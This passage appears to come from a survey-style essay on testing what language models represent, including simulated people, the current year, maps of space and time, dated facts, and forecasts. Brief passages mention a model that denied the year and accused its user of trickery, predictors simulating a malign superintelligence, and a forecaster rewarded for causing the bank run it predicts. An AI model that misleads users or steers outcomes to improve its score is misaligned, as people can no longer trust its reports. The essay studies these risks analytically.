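However, the score can exceed 1. Suppose Ana has a 70 percent chance of saying yes each time she answers a certain yes-or-no question. If she answers it twice, her answers will agree 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A simulation that always answers yes will match her first answer 70 percent of the time, so it will score about 1.2 (0.7 / 0.58). It predicts her usual answer but doesn't reproduce how often she gives the other one.

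The score also needs a baseline. If the most common answers in Ana's age group would match 55 of her answers, a simulation that matches 60 has captured very little that is specific to her.

### Why accuracy for a group doesn't carry over to its members

A simulation that predicts a group more accurately can predict its individual members less accurately. Suppose 60 percent of a town's residents support a new bypass. One simulation answers "yes" for 60 percent of its simulated residents, chosen at random. It gets the town's level of support exactly right, but on average it matches only 52 percent of the real residents (0.6² + 0.4²). A second simulation answers "yes" for everybody. It is right about 60 percent of the residents but wrongly predicts unanimous support.

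A simulation can also be wrong even if it gets the percentages right on every question. If half of a village hunts and the other half is vegetarian, a simulation could get both figures right and still make a quarter of the villagers vegetarian hunters. To catch this, a tester has to check which answers occur together in the same person.

Existing simulations have trouble even with groups. Li, Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models reproduced the overall results of studies on people, but also work in which the models caricatured identity groups and misstated how opinions were distributed.

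A group can also be the people who lived in a certain past period. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined models that played characters with the beliefs of their time. One probe separated false claims that people of an era accepted from other false claims, and its direction was almost at right angles to that of a probe for truth. The models therefore have some information about what people believed that isn't just a weaker form of their information about the facts. But these old beliefs were plausible falsehoods, so the probe may have detected how plausible a claim sounds rather than who believed it.

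We can test whether a model represents a member or only the group by changing the member and keeping the group fixed, the same approach as in Noor's stories. We could choose two dairy farmers of the same age from the same county who disagree about the bypass, give the model an interview with each that doesn't mention the bypass, and ask it to predict each farmer's view of it. If the model predicts the same answer for both, it may represent farmers well as a group, but it can't distinguish these two on this question.

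## Checking a model of the present, the past and the future

The correct answer to "What year is it?" changes every January, but a trained model stays the same, so a tester has to decide which year counts as correct before scoring the model's answer.

### The implied year and the stated year

Verb tense shows what a writer takes to be the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find the year that a language model's tenses imply. It gives models prompts such as "In 1960 there" and compares the probability of a past-tense verb ("was" or "were") with that of a present or future one ("is", "are" or "will"). A model's implied year is the earliest year for which the present and future verbs together are more likely than the past ones.

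In a test of 13 base models, which have had only next-token training, the implied year was on average 0.85 years, or about ten months, from the model's cutoff (the date of the latest text in its training data). An older method, which finds the dated versions of documents that a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years.

The implied year was too early in eight of the 13 models and too late in only one. Part of the reason may be that people keep mentioning a year after it has ended. Suppose a collection has equally many documents from every year up to 2023, and each document mentions its own year three times in the present tense and each of the previous four years once in the past tense. The year 2019 then gets four past-tense mentions for every three in the present tense, and 2020 gets equal numbers of each. The year 2021 gets only two past-tense mentions for every three in the present tense,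 so the implied year is 2021, although the cutoff is 2023.

Simple counts support this kind of explanation. OLMo2 is a family of open models pre-trained in two stages on different data. In samples of that data, van Adrichem and colleagues counted which verbs follow "In [year] there". The counts implied 2020 as the present year for the first stage and 2024 for the second. The years implied by the two OLMo2 models also rose, from 2021 and 2022 after the first stage to 2023 and 2024 after the second.

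The researchers also asked models for the year directly, using ten different prompts. Before fine-tuning, the OLMo2 models' average answers ranged from 2011 to 2016, and the smaller model's answers varied widely from prompt to prompt. After fine-tuning on example conversations, both models consistently gave 2023. When the researchers removed all the years from those conversations, the smaller model consistently gave 2021. When they shifted the years instead, the stated year shifted with them. So fine-tuning makes a model's answers consistent, and the years in the conversations influence which year it gives.

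The researchers also asked about recent events, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. OLMo2's base models gave an answer that was right for 2023 only 4 percent of the time, and one that was right for an earlier year 81 percent of the time.

### Telling a model that the year has changed

Developers often put the date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with every year from 1900 to 2250. In a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo2 fine-tuned to use such prompts, the stated year matched the prompt 94.6 percent of the time. The implied year matched it 1.7 percent of the time and was always between 2019 and 2030.

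Those two figures come from one small model. Others varied a lot:

| Model | Stated year matches the prompt (%) | Implied year matches the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100.0 | 15.7 |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.1 | 39.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 53.3 |

Many of the target years are absurd, and a model that keeps its usual tenses when told that it is 1900 isn't obviously wrong. But the small OLMo2 model also failed on reasonable years. When the prompt gave 2017, the model's implied year was 2020.

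The two years also seem to depend on different parts of the network. Using distributed alignment search, the researchers found a single direction in OLMo2-7B's activations that controls the tense, at the last token of the year in layers 4 to 22. They found no comparable mechanism for the stated year, since the effects of disabling parts of the network varied with the question's wording. Editing the weights to change one year left the other almost unchanged.

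The tense direction also responds to numbers that aren't years. The researchers took its value from the number 1789 in a sum such as "732 − 1 + 1789" and copied it into a sentence about a different year. In several early layers, swaps like this produced the tense that a real year would call for over 90 percent of the time. A random direction scored 14 percent because some swaps don't call for a change. By layer 20 the success rate had dropped to 35 percent. So in early layers the direction may encode only the size of a four-digit number, and someone who tested it there only with years would have described it too narrowly.

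### What "now" refers to

In pre-training, the correct tense depends on when someone wrote the document. A model completing a letter from 1987 should continue "In 1990 there" with "will", even if its training data runs to 2023. With no clue to the date, the best a model can do is weigh all the possible dates of writing by probability. The implied year is a summary of those probabilities, so it can be accurate without being a belief about today's date.

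For a chat assistant, "now" usually means the date of the conversation. Suppose a model's training data ends in December 2023, and people use it equally often in each month from September 2024 to February 2026. If it can't see the date, its best guess for the current year is 2025, which is right for 12 of those 18 months. Answering "2023" would correctly report the year of the cutoff but would be wrong in all 18 months.

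Sometimes the relevant date is the one in the text, rather than the model's training cutoff or the date of the conversation. If a user asks for the next page of a diary set in 1940, the tenses should fit 1940. A tester who wants to know whether a model "knows what year it is" should therefore specify which of the three dates they mean, and a good assistant may need to keep track of all of them.

### Maps of space and time

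The dates of past events don't change, so they are easier to score. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models the names of about 40,000 places and 37,500 historical figures, along with news headlines and the titles of works of art. They trained linear probes to read each place's coordinates, or each person's year of death, from the activations at the end of the name. In the largest model, the probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.91 for places worldwide and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for places within New York City.

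Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that a probe could do well even if the model had no map. The model might store only which country each place is in, and the probe could learn where the countries are. So they left out one country at a time when training the probe. Leaving out a place's country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16, on a measure where 0.5 is chance. The probes tended to get the relative direction of a missing country right but not its exact position. Leaving out whole centuries hardly affected the results for people.

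"Language Models Represent Space and Time" also reports single neurons that track time. Fixing the value of one of these neurons while the model completed sentences about when a song, film or book was written changed the predicted decade. This suggests that the model uses some information about dates, but doesn't show that it uses everything the probes detected.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) compared these maps with something much simpler by repeating the probes on static word vectors, such as those from Word2Vec, which stay the same in every context. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. He also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia entries, which distinguish people or places with the same name.

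| What the probe reads | Latitude ($R^2$) | Typical error for places (km) | Year of death ($R^2$) | Typical error for people (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Vectors for Wikipedia entries | 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

Llama 2 is clearly better than the Wikipedia vectors at locating places, but barely better at placing people in time. The vectors have an advantage because they are already matched to the right person, whereas Llama 2 has to identify the person from the name.

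An $R^2$ of 0.82 also sounds more precise than it is. Suppose deaths are spread evenly over 2,800 years, roughly the range of this dataset. If we know only the century of each death and always guess its middle, we fail to explain $(100/2800)^2$, or about 0.1 percent, of the variance. The $R^2$ is then 0.999, although we can't tell which of two people from the same century died first. Llama 2 can barely tell either, since the correlation between its predicted and true years of death within centuries was only 0.12.

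Vocabulary is one source of this coarse information. Barenholtz found that the vectors for places further east tended to be more similar to those for British spellings such as "organising". *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a more general explanation. How often two words for times or places appear together depends mainly on how far apart those times or places are, which is enough for linear probes to recover dates and coordinates. The representation may be more complicated than a straight line. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses Gurnee and Tegmark's data to fit curves and surfaces for time and space in Llama 2.

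When Barenholtz left out whole periods, Llama 2 had an $R^2$ of 0.19, which is poor but better than the static vectors, which scored below zero. He doesn't conclude that language models lack world models. His results mean that a probe for dates needs static vectors as a control, just as a probe for a game board needs an untrained network.

People who are often written about alongside a much earlier era would make a good test. The archaeologist Howard Carter died in 1939, but texts about him are full of pharaohs because he discovered Tutankhamun's tomb. An internal state that tracks when people lived should place him in the twentieth century, while one that tracks the words around a name might place him much earlier. Grammar also needs to be checked, because *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) names grammatical variation as another possible explanation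 for signals of time, although its preliminary controls did not remove the signal.

### Facts that were true only for a while

Knowing when someone died is different from knowing what was true in a given year. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 2,003 facts that held for a limited period, such as Samarkand being part of the Soviet Union. It checked whether a model gave the answer a higher probability when the prompt named a date when the answer was correct than when it named a date when the answer was wrong. The five best models did so in 72 to 83 percent of comparisons.

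No model got every comparison right for more than 6 percent of the facts, but this standard is very strict. Each fact had about 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates, divided equally between years, months and days. Comparing every correct date with every incorrect one of the same precision gives about 270 comparisons per fact. A model that was right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 270 right for only about 7 percent of facts. The share of correct comparisons is therefore more informative, and by that measure the models made frequent mistakes.

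In *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025), Park, Yoon and colleagues looked for the parts of a network that connect a fact to its year. They found attention heads that mattered for questions such as who was president of South Korea in 2004, but not for facts that never change. Disabling two of them in a Llama 2 model reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 29.7 to 25.6 percent for dated facts, and only from 61.8 to 61.7 percent for timeless ones. The heads also responded to phrases like "in the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", so they aren't just detecting four-digit numbers. But the model kept most of its performance on dated facts without the two heads, so other parts must also handle dates.

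### The order of events and the order of learning

A model can also contain information about when it learned something, which is different from when the event happened. Someone might read about the Moon landing before reading about Napoleon, for example. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether activations encode the order of learning. They took facts about 16,000 famous people, replaced each name with a made-up one, and divided the people into six similar groups. They then fine-tuned a small Llama model on one group after another.

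The average activations for the six groups lay along a line in the order of training. A linear probe distinguished the earliest group from the latest with over 90 percent accuracy, even for people who weren't in the probe's training data. The people's real dates can't easily explain this, because the groups were similar apart from when the model learned about them.

When the researchers trained the model again on one of the earlier groups, that group moved to the "most recent" end of the line, so the line doesn't record when the model was first trained on a group. It doesn't simply record the latest exposure either, because training longer on a group also moved it towards the recent end, and the order was still partly readable (63 percent accuracy, where 50 is chance) after 30 further rounds of training on all the groups mixed together. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open exactly what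 the line tracks.

With extra fine-tuning, a model could report which of two stages a name came from about 80 percent of the time. There is no evidence yet that models use this information in ordinary tasks, and the experiments used small models and artificial names.

The finding matters for anyone who probes for dates, because if developers train a model on older text first and newer text later, the order of learning will match the order of events, and a probe for one will also seem to detect the other. To tell the two orders apart, we could teach the model about a medieval king in the last stage of training. A state that tracks historical dates should place him in the Middle Ages, while one that tracks training order should place him among the newest material.

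### Predicting an event and predicting text about it

Suppose a town's bridge has a 30 percent chance of closing tomorrow because of ice. The local paper writes about the bridge on 90 percent of the days when it closes and on 10 percent of the days when it stays open. The chance that the bridge closes and the paper writes about it is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the chance that it stays open and the paper writes about it is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. If tomorrow's paper has an article about the bridge, there is a 79 percent chance that the bridge is closed (0.27 / 0.34).

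A model that predicts the newspaper perfectly will therefore continue "The bridge was" with "closed" 79 percent of the time. That rate is correct for the text but much higher than the rate at which the bridge is actually closed. To convert between the two rates, we need to know how the newspaper chooses its stories.

Even with a clear target, forecasts are harder to score than maps because they are usually probabilities. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast $f$ and the outcome $o$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

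$$\mathbb{E}[(f-o)^2] = (f-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when $f$ equals $q$. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability. The absolute difference between $f$ and $o$ is not proper. If an event has a 70 percent chance, the expected difference is 0.42 for an honest forecast of 0.7 but only 0.3 for a forecast of 1, so this score rewards exaggeration. The loss that developers use to train language models is proper, but it applies to tokens, so it rewards the right probabilities for text.

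A single outcome can't show that a probability was wrong unless the forecast was 0 or 1. If a model gives rain a 70 percent chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been right, because dry days should follow 30 percent of such forecasts. Many outcomes together can show a mistake. After 100 forecasts of 70 percent on unrelated days, we would expect rain on roughly 61 to 79 of them. If it rained on only 50, the forecasts were almost certainly too high. We would learn much less from 100 questions that all depend on the same election.

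Good forecasts must do more than match the observed frequencies. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who always gives a 50 percent chance of rain is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Another forecaster gives 90 percent on half the days and 10 percent on the rest, and is also perfectly calibrated. Her average score is 0.09, because she can distinguish days when rain is likely from days when it isn't.

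In the experiments on hidden Markov models, researchers knew the true probabilities and could compare a network's beliefs with them directly. For real events we don't know $q$, so we don't know the best possible score. An average score of 0.2 could be excellent for coin-like events and poor for predictable ones. Comparing forecasters on the same questions helps, because the term $q(1-q)$ is then the same for everyone. The questions should also be about events after the model's cutoff, since otherwise the model may recall what happened.

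### Looking ahead in a story

Researchers can also test whether a model tracks the future of a story it is writing. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters to write 2,000 long stories. Another AI model marked the important events and labelled each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the physical world. The researchers then tested whether a probe could predict the labels of later events from the activations at the end of an earlier one.

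In all four models, the probes did better than a constant guess for at least the next four events. That doesn't mean the models had planned those events, since any reader could notice that an unresolved quarrel makes a later event about a relationship more likely. To account for this, Jung and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on another model's summary vectors of the story so far. The probes on the four models' own activations reliably beat these only for the next event. A stronger predictor that read only the text might reduce that advantage.

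The future is an unusual target because the model itself produces the event it represents. A weather forecaster can't control whether it rains, but a model that represents "a quarrel comes next" can make that representation correct by writing a quarrel. The representation may therefore be closer to a plan than a forecast.

Interventions support this for one of the two models tested. When the researchers pushed OLMo's activations towards "the next event concerns a relationship", the average share of such events rose by 17 percentage points. Pushing the other way lowered it by 24 points. The pushes also affected other kinds of event, and stronger ones caused repetitive or broken stories. The same method didn't work in Gemma, although its next events were at least as easy to predict. Researchers could test whether a model can forecast a story as well as plan one by stopping partway through human-written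 stories and probing for events the model can't change.

### Documents dated in the future

Some proposals would use a language model as a forecaster by giving it a document with a future date, such as a newspaper front page from 2035, and letting it write the rest. It isn't clear what a correct continuation would be. Suppose all the training data comes from before the end of 2025. Two different predictors could both do well on it:

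- A *face-value predictor* treats the date as true and predicts what people will write in 2035.
- An *archive predictor* treats every document as part of a collection that ended in 2025. A page dated 2035 must then be fiction, a forecast or a misprint, and it continues the page accordingly.

The two predictors can agree on every document with an ordinary date. The training data contains no real newspaper from 2035, so training can't reward the face-value predictor for predicting one correctly. It may even favour the archive predictor, because the few pages in the data with future dates are fiction, forecasts or misprints.

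For example, suppose one document in 100,000 has a false future date, and a model assigns only a one in ten million probability to a document being genuine and from after its training cutoff. When a document has a future date, the model will rate the date as 100 times more likely to be false than true. Its continuation may be good science fiction but tell us very little about what the model predicts will actually happen.

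This can also affect ordinary use, where genuine documents from after the cutoff are common. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a 2025 post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about a model that kept denying that the year was 2025 and inventing reasons why he must be tricking it.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers how people could use powerful predictors by telling them to assume that something is true. It warns that more ambitious requests require less likely assumptions, which increases the risk from whatever the model ends up simulating. It also finds that assuming a good outcome works best if the predictor assigns a low probability to a malign superintelligence already existing. So the output can depend on both the model's forecast of events and its guess about what kind of world produced the text.

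We can test how a model treats future dates by holding back genuine documents from the year after its cutoff and measuring how well it predicts them with their real dates, with earlier dates and with no dates. If the real dates help, the model probably treats them as true to some extent. This test wouldn't show how the model treats dates ten years ahead, because no documents from then exist yet.

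### When the forecast changes the outcome

A published forecast can affect what it predicts. Suppose a bank's customers trust a model that forecasts the chance of a run on the bank. If the published forecast is at least 0.5, they panic and the chance of a run is 0.9; if it is lower, they stay calm and the chance is 0.1. The table uses the squared score from above.

| Announced forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected score (lower is better) |
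|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both perfectly accurate and have the same expected score, so accuracy gives no reason to choose between them, even though one will probably cause the bank to fail.

The problem gets worse if a high forecast raises the chance of a run to 0.99. Announcing 0.99 would then have an expected score of about 0.01, which is better than the 0.09 for announcing 0.1. A proper scoring rule would reward the model for causing the run, because that makes the outcome easier to predict.

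Other forecasts make themselves inaccurate. Suppose drivers avoid a road when a jam is forecast, so that the chance of a jam is 0.2 if the model announces a probability of at least 0.5, and 0.8 if it announces a lower one. Then no probability the model announces can be accurate.

Cummins's account of error relies on content and target being independent, but here they aren't, because the content of the announcement helps determine the probability we would judge it against. One solution is to choose a target that the announcement can't change. For the bank, we could ask the model how likely a run is after each possible forecast. The correct answer is 0.9 for forecasts of at least 0.5 and 0.1 for the rest, whichever forecast the model announces. Someone still has to decide which forecast to announce, but that is a choice about what should happen to the bank rather than a question of accuracy.

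### Scoring what would have happened

We could also ask the model how likely a bank run would be if nobody published a forecast. To score its answers, a regulator could collect forecasts for many banks, keep a randomly chosen tenth of them secret, and score only those. The secret forecasts can't affect the banks' customers, so the model can't improve its score by using them to start or prevent a run.

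The regulator has to choose at random which banks' forecasts to publish. If it published forecasts only for banks in trouble, runs would be more common at banks with published forecasts even if nobody read them. A model could then correctly predict more runs at those banks and still be wrong about how publishing a forecast affects the chance of a run.

The same approach works for many "what if" questions, but only for groups. If a drug trial gives the drug to a random half of the patients, we can compare a model's forecasts with the recovery rates in both halves. But we see only one outcome for each patient, so we never find out whether a patient who took the drug would have recovered without it. Games and simulators avoid this limit because we can return to exactly the same position and try the other move.

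Some questions have no known answer to score a model against. For example, it rained heavily the night before the Battle of Waterloo, and people still argue about whether Napoleon would have won on dry ground. A tester can check whether a model gives accurate speeds for moving guns of the period over mud, and whether its answers about the battle are consistent with each other, but not whether it is right about who would have won on dry ground, because there is no record of such a battle.
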